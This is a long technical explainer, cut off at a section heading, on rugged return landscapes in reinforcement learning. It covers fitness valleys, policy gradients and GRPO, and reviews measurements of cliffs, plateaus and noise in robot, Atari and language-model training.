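# Rugged Reward Landscapes in Reinforcement Learning and the Problem of Crossing Valleys

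## Return landscapes, fitness valleys and how policy gradients learn

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that preceded high scores more likely. Engineers long used the method mainly for robots and games, but it is now also a standard way to improve language models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection, which can get stuck when every small change to the current form lowers fitness, even if a better form is a few changes away. Ordinary neural network training seems to run into few such barriers. But reinforcement learning has to find its own examples of success, which may bring the barriers back.

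### A valley between two genes

In 1932, the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the picture of evolution as movement over hilly ground. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines a fitness landscape as a map from genotypes to fitness, in which two genotypes are neighbours if they differ at a single position.

Two genes are enough to make a valley. Suppose the first gene has variants a and A, the second has b and B, and the fitnesses are 1.00 for ab, 0.95 for Ab, 0.95 for aB and 1.10 for AB. If the effects of the two mutations added up, AB would have a fitness of 0.90. The extra 0.20 is epistasis, which means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are already present. Changing a to A lowers fitness by 0.05 when the second gene is b but raises it by 0.15 when the second gene is B, and changing b to B depends on the first gene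 in the same way. Biologists call this reversal reciprocal sign epistasis. A population that starts at ab and moves only uphill, one mutation at a time, never leaves. Real populations sometimes cross, at a speed that depends on their size and mutation rate, but *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes such valleys as impassable in many regimes of population dynamics.

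Valleys of this kind occur in nature. Kvitek and Sherlock (2011), in *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations*, found one in evolving yeast, with the signs reversed. Mutations in the genes *MTH1* and *HXT6/HXT7* each helped alone, but carrying both lowered fitness, which kept them out of the same lineage. In a classic experiment that Srivastava and colleagues review, five mutations together made a bacterial enzyme far better at resisting an antibiotic. Of the 120 orders in which the five can arise, only 18 raised resistance at every step.

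However, such a conflict does not always create a trap. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022), in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign*, used tools from topology to show that a landscape with *n* peaks must contain at least *n* − 1 cases of reciprocal sign epistasis. But a landscape with many genes can have a single peak even though almost any randomly chosen pair of genes shows the conflict. A landscape with many peaks may also be easy to travel. In the measured landscape of the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase, the high peaks essentially share one very large basin from which uphill paths lead to them.

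### Why supervised training seems to escape

In supervised training, a network learns to reproduce given answers. Its loss is an average over examples, $F(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(y_i, f_\theta(x_i))$, where $\ell$ measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, so even a very inaccurate network gets a graded signal from every example. Having many dimensions also helps. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that points with zero slope and high error are almost always saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. A local minimum has to curve upward in every direction, which is exponentially unlikely in high dimensions unless the error is already close to the minimum. Tests on small image-classifying networks fit this prediction. Saddles still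 slow training because the loss is nearly flat around them, which can make them look like local minima. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, caution that poor local minima can exist in networks of any width. The theorems they discuss rule out, under stated conditions, only enclosed basins that don't contain a global minimum. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that small language models start in sharply curved regions, where large steps make the loss spike and stall, and then move to flatter ones.

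### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

A policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the total reward collected in one episode. For a language model, the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), an episode is one complete answer, and the return is usually a single score for that answer, often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A rollout is one sampled episode. The return landscape maps the policy's parameters to its return or expected return, just as a fitness landscape maps genotypes to fitness.

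Policy gradient methods climb this landscape by a formula that Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, set out. With sums over situations and actions in place of their expectations, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s} d_\theta(s)\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A_\theta(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The left side of the equation is the direction in which the parameters $\theta$ should move to raise the expected return $J(\theta)$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The weight $d_\theta(s)$ is the share of time, discounted in the same way, that the policy $\pi_\theta$ spends in situation $s$. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the parameter change that makes action $a$ more probable. The advantage $A_\theta(s,a)$ is the return that follows from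 taking $a$ in $s$, minus the policy's average return from $s$. The method runs the current policy, then raises the probability of each action in proportion to how much better than expected it turned out, and lowers it if it turned out worse.

In reinforcement learning, the weights in both sums come from the policy's own behavior, whereas the examples in supervised training stay the same whatever the network does. A robot controller that falls over on its second step collects data about falling and none about walking. This dependence also has benefits. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two ways of training a language model on its own correct answers. One sampled answers from the initial model and the other from the current model, and the second performed clearly better later in training.

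The other consequence concerns actions that the policy rarely takes. Suppose that the policy is a plain table with one adjustable preference for each action in each situation, turned into probabilities by the usual exponential (softmax) rule. The formula then reduces to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a).$$

An excellent action with a probability of one in a million gets a push a million times weaker than its advantage alone would give. In practice, the learner estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, so it usually never samples the action and gives it no direct push. The action's probability can still rise as a side effect, because lowering the probability of a bad action raises the others and because updates made in other situations change the same network parameters, but neither effect singles out the good action.

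The two-gene example carries over directly. Suppose that a policy chooses A with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, independently, and that its return equals the fitness given above. The expected return is

$$J(p,q)=1-0.05p-0.05q+0.20pq.$$

The slope in $p$ is $-0.05+0.20q$, which is positive only if $q$ exceeds one quarter. A policy that starts with both probabilities at one half therefore climbs to AB, while one that starts with both at one tenth slides back to ab. The valley still exists when probabilities replace genes, but it only stops policies that start on the ab side of it.

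If the second choice can depend on the first, as later tokens in an answer depend on earlier ones, the policy can learn to pick B whenever it has picked A. Learning this never lowers the return, and once B follows A more than a third of the time, picking A more often raises the return too. The valley is therefore gone, even though the four payoffs are the same. A policy that never picks A is now on flat ground, because what it would do after A doesn't affect the return. If a policy sometimes picks A, training makes A rarer for as long as A does worse on average, so the policy may stop picking A before it learns what should follow.

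### GRPO and the group with equal scores

The formula needs an estimate of the expected return, or there is nothing to compare an action with. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheap one under the name group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has since become common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training of language models on answers that a program can check. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ answers, 64 in the original work. If their scores are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, every token of answer $i$ gets the advantage

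$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If one of eight answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. Training then makes the correct answer much more likely and each wrong answer slightly less likely.

If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, so the version in *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to it. All eight advantages are then zero, and the question contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. GRPO's objective also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which can still change the parameters but contains no information about which answers were right.

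The same thing happens when every answer is correct. *DAPO* (2025), a training system built on GRPO, discards both kinds of question and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. This keeps the updates from weakening as the model masters more questions, but it doesn't help the model learn from questions it always fails, of which there can be many. Guo and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question on a set of about 14,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got no correct answer on 46.6% of them, and Qwen3-8B-Base on 25.8%. The models would surely answer some of these questions correctly if sampled more, since 32 samples will usually miss a correct answer that has a one in a thousand chance of appearing.

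Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives a correct answer more weight when correct answers are rarer. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 2.65 for one success in 8 and 7.9 for one in 64. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this extra weight on questions with little variation as a bias, and reports a proposal to drop the division. Dropping it weakens the signal from questions where only a few answers out of many succeed. With or without the division, all advantages are zero in a group with no correct answers.

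### Noise, ruggedness, cliffs, plateaus and valleys

Training can stall for several reasons, including the one practitioners often give, that the run is stuck in a local optimum. These causes can all produce the same flat learning curve, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Term | Picture | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | A smooth hill filmed with a shaking camera | The roughness shrinks as the number of episodes grows |
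| Ruggedness | Ground so broken that a tiny step may lead far up or far down | The roughness stays however many episodes one runs |
| Cliff | A good path with a sheer drop just ahead | The return collapses a short way along the direction of the update |
| Plateau | A desert with no slope underfoot | The return barely changes in any nearby direction |
| Valley | Low ground between two hills | Every path open to the learner loses return before it gains |

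Sampling noise will make a plot of a return landscape look jagged if it is made from few rollouts, even if the landscape itself is smooth. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points with 64 rollouts and half a point with 10,000. To check whether suspected cliffs were real or just noise, *Cliff Diving* (2022), a study of return landscapes in standard test environments, ran 1,000 episodes before and 1,000 after a few gradient steps.

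The reward landscape can also be rugged when the supervised loss is smooth. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) plotted the imitation loss and the reward over the same parameters for policies that learn by imitating an expert. The loss was nearly linear, but the reward from running the policy changed sharply, with good and bad policies very close together along the directions in which training moves. How rugged a landscape appears depends partly on how ruggedness is measured. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) perturbs 64 copies of a policy and records how large the perturbation must be before half of them can no longer do the task. The ratios it reports between training methods change with the chosen thresholds.

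Cliffs and plateaus are easiest to see with few parameters. *Shaping in Practice* (2017) mapped the reward of a hopping robot over two angles. The map showed a single peak on a flat surface. On one side of the peak, the reward fell abruptly from high to zero, and beyond that border the robot tended to crash. A learner that starts on the flat part has no slope to follow, although no valley separates it from the peak. The biological model in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* treats a plateau as the limiting case of a valley, in which the intermediate form has no fitness disadvantage.

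Valleys are the hardest landscape feature to establish. A dip in return along the straight line between two policies is weak evidence of a valley, because another path may avoid the dip. To show that a valley exists, one must rule out every such path that the learner could take, which is seldom possible outside small, exactly solvable cases.

In *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign*, Rubin and Ringel (2026) study a policy that reads a sequence of symbols, writes one token per symbol, and earns a reward only if the last token is the product of the whole sequence under a fixed multiplication table. For the simplest version, they proved that if each step has its own lookup table and the input symbols are unrelated, a chain of single-entry changes leads from any deterministic policy to a perfect one without ever lowering the reward, so there are no valleys to cross. Training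 still fell far short of a perfect policy on many of these tasks, even with exact gradients and no sampling noise, because it could not drift across stretches of equal reward. Periodically redrawing 2% of the lookup table entries at random often helped.

True barriers appeared when Rubin and Ringel changed the set-up. When all steps had to share one table, most starting points led to a barrier, but it was shallow and involved only a few input sequences. When neighbouring symbols were correlated, the barriers were deep but stopped only about 12% of runs. These cases would be hard to distinguish from a learning curve alone, and they need different remedies. More rollouts per update reduce sampling noise, but they don't help a learner on a perfectly flat part of the landscape, and at the edge of a valley they only make it more certain that the return ahead is lower.

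## Measurements of return landscapes in control tasks and games

Rubin and Ringel could tell plateaus from barriers because their multiplication task is small enough to analyse exactly. A simulated robot's policy is a neural network with thousands or sometimes millions of parameters, so nobody can compute its whole return landscape. Researchers instead examine small pieces of such landscapes, mostly for simulated robots that learn to run or hop and for Atari video games.

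### Slices through a landscape

Researchers usually measure a return landscape along a slice of parameter space. They take a trained policy with parameters $\theta$, pick two directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and measure the return of the policies $\theta+\alpha d_1+\beta d_2$ on a grid of values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The returns form a hilly surface with the trained policy in the middle. A slice along a single direction gives a line plot and needs far fewer runs.

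The measured landscape depends on the directions in which the policy parameters are varied. Random directions give a rough picture of the return around a policy, while the policy gradient direction shows the return where the next updates are likely to move the parameters. A third option is to measure return along the straight line between two trained policies, $\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2$, and check whether it dips between them.

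Random directions need a correction. In most of these networks, one can multiply all the weights that lead into a unit by ten and divide the weights that lead out of it by ten without changing what the network computes. A perturbation of fixed size would be large for one version of the network and small for the other. *Filter normalisation*, which *Cliff Diving* adopted from work on image classifiers, deals with this by rescaling the random direction unit by unit:

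$$d_{i,j}\leftarrow\frac{d_{i,j}}{\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_{i,j}\rVert.$$

Here $d_{i,j}$ is the direction's component for unit $j$ of layer $i$, and $\theta_{i,j}$ holds that unit's weights. Each unit is then perturbed in proportion to the size of its own weights. No comparable standard exists for slices along the gradient, so the scale of the axis is partly a matter of choice. The same slope looks steeper on a longer axis.

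A slice also leaves out nearly all of a landscape with thousands of dimensions. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) used functions of known shape to work out what random slices miss. A slice of a simple bowl never looks more stretched than the bowl itself, and it often looks rounder. A slice can also miss a second peak entirely. One of their test functions has a peak at the point $(1,\dots,1)$ and a lower one at $(-1,\dots,-1)$, each about one unit wide. In 100 dimensions these peaks are 20 units apart, and a typical random plane through one of them passes almost 20 units from the other, so the plot shows a single hill.

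A planar slice of a return landscape mostly errs by hiding structure, not by adding it. If the slice looks stretched or bent, so is the landscape. However, a single curved ridge can cross the plane twice and look like two separate hills. Slices therefore reveal little about valleys. A plot with one peak is very weak evidence that no better peak exists, and when a plot has two peaks, a ridge outside the plane may connect them.

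When a policy has only one parameter, its whole return landscape can be plotted as a curve. Hämäläinen and colleagues simulated balancing a pendulum upright with a controller that multiplies the pendulum's angle by one number to get the force it applies. The cost function penalizes both the angle and the effort. The best setting is near −0.1, but there is a worse optimum near 0, where the controller saves effort by letting the pendulum hang. The settings in between are worse than either, and with one parameter there is no way around them, so any learner that takes small steps faces a true valley. The valley became more pronounced as the episodes grew longer.

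Their slices of a humanoid robot's policy, a network with more than two million parameters, looked much easier to optimize. The surface had one broad peak and hardly changed as episode length increased from one second to ten. Ending the episode as soon as the robot fell also removed local optima from the plots. However, by their own analysis of random slices, the single peak is the least reliable feature of these plots.

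### The effect of too few samples

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined how good the gradient estimates are in ordinary training. It studied trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), two methods designed to avoid overly large updates. TRPO limits how far an update may move the policy's action probabilities. PPO clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability, so that moving the ratio beyond a set distance brings no further gain in the objective. Typical implementations of both estimate each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs, each consisting of a situation and the action taken in it.

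Ilyas and colleagues compared repeated gradient estimates from the same policy with each other and with a near-exact gradient computed from ten million state-action pairs. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. On a simulated humanoid, the hardest of their tasks, the usual estimates agreed poorly with the near-exact gradient, and the similarity was sometimes zero or negative. Agreement got worse as training went on, although the robots were still improving and were far from the maximum reward.

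One reason is that pairs from the same episode are not independent. Once a robot can stay on its feet for 1,000 steps, 2,000 pairs come from only two episodes. The policies presumably improve anyway because, over thousands of updates, random errors partly cancel while even a small component in the right direction adds up. Modest reductions in noise also seem to matter a great deal. Subtracting a learned estimate of the expected return made the gradients only slightly more consistent at 2,000 pairs, and the estimate was off by about 50%. Yet agents trained without any such baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

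Ilyas and colleagues plotted the return around a humanoid policy after 150 TRPO updates, along the direction of the next update and a random direction. When they used few episodes per point, the surface was too jagged to tell good policies from bad ones. The same region was fairly smooth when they used many episodes, so most of the jaggedness was sampling noise.

More samples did not fix everything. TRPO and PPO don't climb the return directly. They collect data with the current policy $\pi_0$ and then look for a new policy $\pi_\theta$ that increases a *surrogate objective*,

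$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\,\hat A(s,a)\right],$$

where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage. This approximates the gain in return as long as the new policy visits roughly the same situations as the old one. Early in training, the surrogate and the true return had similar landscapes. Later they came apart, and steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. When Ilyas and colleagues used several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's steps matched the true return much better, but PPO's steps still led to lower return. A falling return can therefore have a cause that has nothing to do with noise or with barriers: the method may simply be climbing a different function.

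### Flat ground, spikes and cliffs

*Cliff Diving* applied filter-normalised slices to 27 environments: five classic toy problems such as pole balancing, ten simulated robots and twelve Atari games. Each plot covers a grid of at least 31 by 31 policies around the best one from a PPO run, and each policy ran for at least 200,000 steps. For four of the environments, the researchers trained 18 agents from different random seeds and got surfaces that looked very similar, so a plot's general character seems to depend on the task rather than the particular run.

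The toy problems have broad peaks that often fill the whole plot. Atari games with frequent rewards also have large, smooth peaks. In games with sparse rewards, where points come only after long sequences of correct moves, the surface tends to be either flat or spiky. Private Eye has a large region of zero reward, with much higher rewards far from the trained policy. Pitfall! is mostly flat with a few deep pits. Freeway is an exception. It has a single smooth peak surrounded by flat regions at several heights, and PPO found a nearly optimal policy for it.

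The flat regions are plateaus, but some of the peaks reportedly missed by training may be noise. *Cliff Diving* reports that the surfaces for Montezuma's Revenge, Solaris and Venture contain higher peaks close to the trained policy that training failed to find. But in Montezuma's Revenge, the standard error of each point averages 65% of the mean reward. If the errors were roughly normal and the true reward were the same everywhere, the highest of the 961 points would still be about three times the true value. In pole balancing, by contrast, the standard error is below 1%.

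The study's best-known result is that, in almost every environment, the return along some slices in the policy gradient direction rises or stays level for a short distance and then drops sharply. The researchers estimated the gradient from a million steps. They count a drop as a cliff if the return falls by at least half within a short distance of the policy and the fall covers at least a quarter of the range of returns across all the lines for that environment. The most extreme cases came from easy tasks such as pole balancing, while the hard Atari games were mostly flat and noisy along the gradient.

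To test whether cliffs affect training, the researchers took 12 policies that faced a cliff and 12 that did not, and trained each a little further with both PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy gradient method without PPO's clipping. They tried eight combinations of step size and batch length. On the cliff policies, A2C reduced return by between 0.3% and 8.5%. On the others, it increased return by up to 4.4% in seven of the eight combinations and reduced it by 0.3% in the remaining one.

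PPO's return changed by no more than 0.4% in either group. *Cliff Diving* takes this as evidence that PPO avoids cliffs. But PPO also barely improved the safe policies, so it may have avoided the falls only because it hardly changed the policies. The comparison also used deliberately poor settings to reach the cliffs, so it doesn't show how often a well-tuned run would encounter one.

A later study offers an explanation for why cliffs lie along the gradient in particular. Curvature describes how fast a slope changes. Suppose that the policy gradient is $g$ and that the return curves downward along it with strength $c$. For a step of size $\eta$, the return is then approximately

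$$J(\theta+\eta g)\approx J(\theta)+\eta\lVert g\rVert^2-\tfrac12 c\,\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

It rises until $\eta=1/c$, falls back to its starting level at $\eta=2/c$, and keeps falling ever faster after that. The drop comes sooner when $c$ is larger.

*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) measured how much of the gradient lies in directions of high curvature, for PPO and for soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that also learns from stored past experience. The researchers computed the 100 directions of highest curvature on twelve tasks. These make up about 2% of the dimensions of a PPO policy and 0.14% of those of an SAC policy, so a random vector would have, on average, only that share of its squared length in the subspace they span. The gradients had a much larger share in this subspace, which changed slowly during training.

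This makes cliffs along the gradient less surprising, but the link is indirect because the study measured the curvature of the training objective and assumed that the return has similar curvature. Ilyas and colleagues had found that these two functions can differ, especially for PPO. The formula above also describes overshooting on a smooth surface, which is a milder problem than a true discontinuity because a shorter step in the same direction would still help.

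### One update away from falling over

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) removed sampling noise by running deterministic policies on simulated robots, in a deterministic simulator and always from the same starting state. Running the same policy twice gives exactly the same return, so any difference in return between two nearby policies is a property of the landscape.

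They trained robots with PPO, SAC and TD3 (a relative of SAC with a deterministic policy), using 20 runs per method and saving ten policies from each run. For each of the 600 policies, they computed 1,000 separate single updates, each from a different batch of data, and measured the return after each one. This gave them, for each policy, a distribution of the returns that training might produce one step later.

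Policies with the same average return had very different distributions. Some barely reacted to an update. Others usually kept their return but occasionally collapsed. To measure this, Rahn and colleagues defined the *left-tail probability* of the post-update return $Y$ as

$$\mathrm{LTP}=P\left[\,0\le Y<\tfrac12\,\mathrm{mode}(Y)\right],$$

the chance that one update leaves the policy with less than half of its most common return. For many policies this was well above zero, and it reached roughly 10%. An ordinary learning curve would not reveal the difference, because a policy that falls after one update in ten and one that never does can have the same average.

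The collapses happened suddenly. Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing policies that were each one update away from the same starting policy. The two collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. A two-legged walker then fell, which ended its episode. A running robot, whose episodes did not end when it fell, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, although it sometimes recovered. In one example with a hopping robot, the fragile policy used a fast, curved gait, while a more robust policy with a similar return hopped upright and often more slowly. Small parameter changes caused a gait that was already close to its limit to fail, rather than making the robot slightly worse at everything.

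The researchers also studied the landscape on a larger scale by testing policies along straight lines between pairs of trained policies. For each environment, they took 500 pairs from the same training run and 500 pairs from different runs, and tested 100 policies along each line. They counted a return below 10% of the worse endpoint's as a collapse. Lines between runs crossed wide regions of very low return, while lines within a run showed almost no drop on average, even in examples where the two policies were more than 100,000 training steps apart. A smaller experiment with PPO on four Atari games showed the same pattern.

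A dip in return between the networks from two training runs does not establish that they ended up on different hills with a valley between them, because the dip may only reflect how their hidden units are ordered. This order is arbitrary, so two networks can compute exactly the same policy with their units shuffled. The point halfway between them averages unrelated weights and may be useless, although the two policies behave identically. Rahn and colleagues leave open whether barriers of low return separate distinct behaviours.

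The lack of valleys within a run is more informative, but supports a narrower conclusion. It suggests that a run settles early into one region and then refines one family of behaviours. These learners did not need to cross valleys to reach their final policies. However, a method that only climbs would produce the same pattern whether or not a better region existed elsewhere, so the result is weak evidence about whether the learners missed one.

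### Steering towards safer ground

Some of the lines within a run led from fragile policies to robust ones without any loss of return. Rahn and colleagues therefore tried to find such paths on purpose. Their procedure lets TD3 propose an update from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, samples the returns that a further update would produce from each of the two, and keeps the proposal only if

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta')\ge(1-\delta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta).$$

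$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of those returns, and $\delta$ is a small tolerance. The version that worked best used $\alpha = 10\%$. The criterion is based on CVaR rather than the left-tail probability because a policy that always does badly cannot collapse, so it would easily pass a test of left-tail probability. After 40 updates, the procedure had reduced the left-tail probability more than plain TD3 had. Each update requires many test episodes.

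*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) retested the rejection procedure and compared it with an alternative that needs less computation. In the alternative, PPO learns to predict the distribution of future returns instead of their average. It then lowers the advantage wherever that distribution has heavy tails, meaning extreme outcomes are relatively common. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer trained ten runs of each method on four simulated robots and measured the standard deviation of the return after a single update.

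| Robot | PPO | PPO with rejection | PPO with tail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The tail penalty cut the spread by 75% for the hopper and the walker, at similar returns. Rejection cut it by 12% to 20% on three robots. Both made HalfCheetah worse. Jabs and colleagues suspect that the penalty helps where PPO's predictions track the real returns poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual variability was 0.20 for the walker and 0.74 for HalfCheetah, which fits this explanation, but four robots are too few to establish a rule. The table does show that the task alone does not determine the fragility, and that training can lead to smoother or rougher parts of the same landscape.

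### Roughness without reinforcement learning

The roughness also appears without reinforcement learning. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* found it around policies trained purely by imitation, even though the setting was as easy as possible, with deterministic physics, a deterministic expert and plenty of data. For a two-legged walker, the researchers tested a dense grid of policies around a trained one, always from the same 20 starting positions. The steepest change in reward was at least 20,000 per unit of distance in parameter space, compared with about 50 for the imitation loss.

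Reward and loss have different units, so the ratio of 400 means little by itself. It is fairer to compare how much each changed between consecutive training updates. The reward could jump by more than half of its maximum, while the loss moved by less than 1% of its range.

The swings occur because errors compound. A slightly wrong action puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar position, where its next action is a little worse. The study proves that in a suitable environment with $H$ steps, a policy error of size $\delta$ can reduce reward by an amount on the order of $H(e^{cH\delta}-1)$ for some constant $c$, even though the imitation loss is at most on the order of $H\delta^2$. Small random differences between training batches are enough to start this process. Fresh expert data at every step did not stop the swings.

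Averaging the policy's parameters during training reduced the swings in reward. The researchers kept a running average, $\tilde\theta\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\tilde\theta+\gamma\theta$, and ran the averaged policy instead of the latest one. In the middle half of training, the range of rewards shrank from 19% of the expert's score to 3% for one standard network, and from 56% to 10% for a transformer, the type of network behind language models. If good policies occupy a small region of parameter space with sharp drops in reward at its edges, training noise repeatedly pushes the latest policy out of that region, while the average stays near the centre.

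It is unclear whether imitation learning produces a rougher return landscape than reinforcement learning. *Butterfly Effects* suggests that returns swing less when a learner gathers its own data, but Rahn and colleagues trained imitators of their TD3 policies and found about the same left-tail probability as in the originals. The difference may be due to the training data. Their imitators learned from everything the original agent had recorded during training, including its early failures, and so had examples of what to do in awkward positions. The imitators in *Butterfly Effects* were trained only on data from an expert that was already performing well.

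### Smooth on average, broken in a single run

Ilyas and colleagues found a landscape that becomes smooth with enough samples, while Rahn and colleagues describe one with discontinuities that more sampling cannot remove. These findings can both be right because the two groups measured different functions.

Take a robot with a single parameter $\theta$ that stays upright and earns 1 if $\theta+\varepsilon\le0$, and otherwise falls and earns 0. The term $\varepsilon$ stands for everything random in an episode, such as the starting position and the noise in the robot's actions. Without randomness, the return drops from 1 to 0 as soon as $\theta$ passes zero. More episodes don't help, since every one of them gives the same result. If $\varepsilon$ instead follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, each episode still has a sharp edge, but the edge lies in a different place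 each time. The expected return is then

$$J(\theta)=\Phi\left(-\frac{\theta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a smooth curve with a maximum steepness of about $0.4/\sigma$. An estimate from $N$ episodes scatters around it, with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt N$ at the steepest point, so a plot made from few episodes looks jagged and one made from many looks smooth.

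Ilyas and colleagues plotted something like $J$, an average over policies that act partly at random. Rahn and colleagues plotted single deterministic episodes. *Butterfly Effects* lies in between, because it averaged over 20 fixed starting positions, which leaves 20 smaller edges in place of one large one. The cliffs in *Cliff Diving* are also compatible with a smooth $J$, because a smooth function can still be very steep. With $\sigma=0.01$, the example above loses almost all of its return over a distance of 0.05.

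The choice of robot may also affect how smooth the measured surface looks. Ilyas and colleagues published a smooth surface for a humanoid, and *Butterfly Effects* found much smaller swings for its humanoid than for its two-legged walker. A finite grid also cannot prove that a function is discontinuous, because it only gives a lower limit on the steepness. But for a learner that moves in steps of a certain size, a jump and an extremely steep slope have much the same effect.

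Engineers often train a robot with random actions and then remove the randomness when they use it. The experts in *Butterfly Effects* were trained this way and lost almost no reward when the randomness was removed. But random actions smooth the landscape that the learner climbs, and a high return on that landscape does not guarantee a high return on the unsmoothed one, where the finished policy runs. Whether a valley blocks learning depends on the smoothed landscape. Random actions can smooth a narrow valley until it is no longer a barrier, but a wide region of low return would remain.

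### What researchers have measured for language models

A language model that samples its answers has a smooth expected return. It is the sum over all possible answers $y$ of the answer's probability times its score,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y),$$

and each probability changes smoothly with the parameters, at least if the network itself is smooth. It may still change fast. If an update raises the log-probability of every token in a 1,000-token answer by just 0.001, the whole answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely. If the model always picks the most probable token instead of sampling, a tiny change can flip one token and send the rest of the answer elsewhere.

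*Butterfly Effects* observed such flips in a language model with 270 million parameters that learned to write children's stories. Within about 20 consecutive updates, the model continued the same opening about a boy, a dog and a ball with a quarrel, a lesson in sharing, or a frog that jumps out of a pit to return the ball. The model was learning to predict text and received no reward, so the experiment shows that small updates can change its outputs, but not that they would have changed any score.

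Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, studied the local curvature of the return in RLVR. Their theory covers a simplified policy in which the log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from a normalising term, and each question has exactly one correct answer. If the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p$, then the slope and the curvature of its expected reward $J_i$ satisfy

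$$\lVert\nabla J_i\rVert\le2X\,p(1-p),\qquad\lVert\nabla^2J_i\rVert\le4X^2\,p(1-p),$$

where $X$ is a constant that depends on how the policy represents questions and answers. The product $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the reward. At $p=\tfrac12$ it is 0.25, and at $p=0.001$ it is about 0.001, so both limits are about 250 times lower. In this model, a question that the policy almost always fails therefore lies on ground that is nearly flat and also nearly straight, which is a plateau. The ground can be steep and strongly curved only where success and failure are both common.

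This gives a reason for GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which the textbook cited in the previous section treats as a bias. The division makes steps larger where the landscape is gentler and smaller where it may curve sharply. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, it raised training accuracy after 300 updates by about 3 percentage points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones, compared with subtracting the mean alone. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions, the difference disappeared.

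Ge and colleagues also checked the link between curvature and reward variance in real training. They used the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to each parameter, as a proxy for curvature. Within the same training iteration, questions with higher reward variance had higher Fisher information. This relation disappeared between different iterations. The results agree with the theory, but the Fisher information is not the curvature of the return itself, and a local measurement cannot detect a valley some distance away.

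Neither study plots a language model's return along a slice or compares many single updates from the same checkpoint. The test that Rahn and colleagues used would apply fairly directly to language models. One would compute many alternative GRPO updates from one checkpoint and score each resulting model on a fixed set of questions, with enough samples to keep the noise small. Straight lines between separate runs might be easier to interpret than they were for robots, because runs that start from the same base model begin with their hidden units in the same order. A dip in return between them would therefore be less likely to come from shuffled units.

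## Mathematical results on roughness and smoothing

A finite number of measurements cannot determine whether a return landscape is very steep or has no gradient. For a deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator, the answer depends largely on how quickly any small differences between two policies grow during an episode and how quickly discounting reduces the weight of later steps. If the differences grow faster than the discount shrinks them, the landscape can be so rough that it has no gradient.

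### Lyapunov and Hölder exponents

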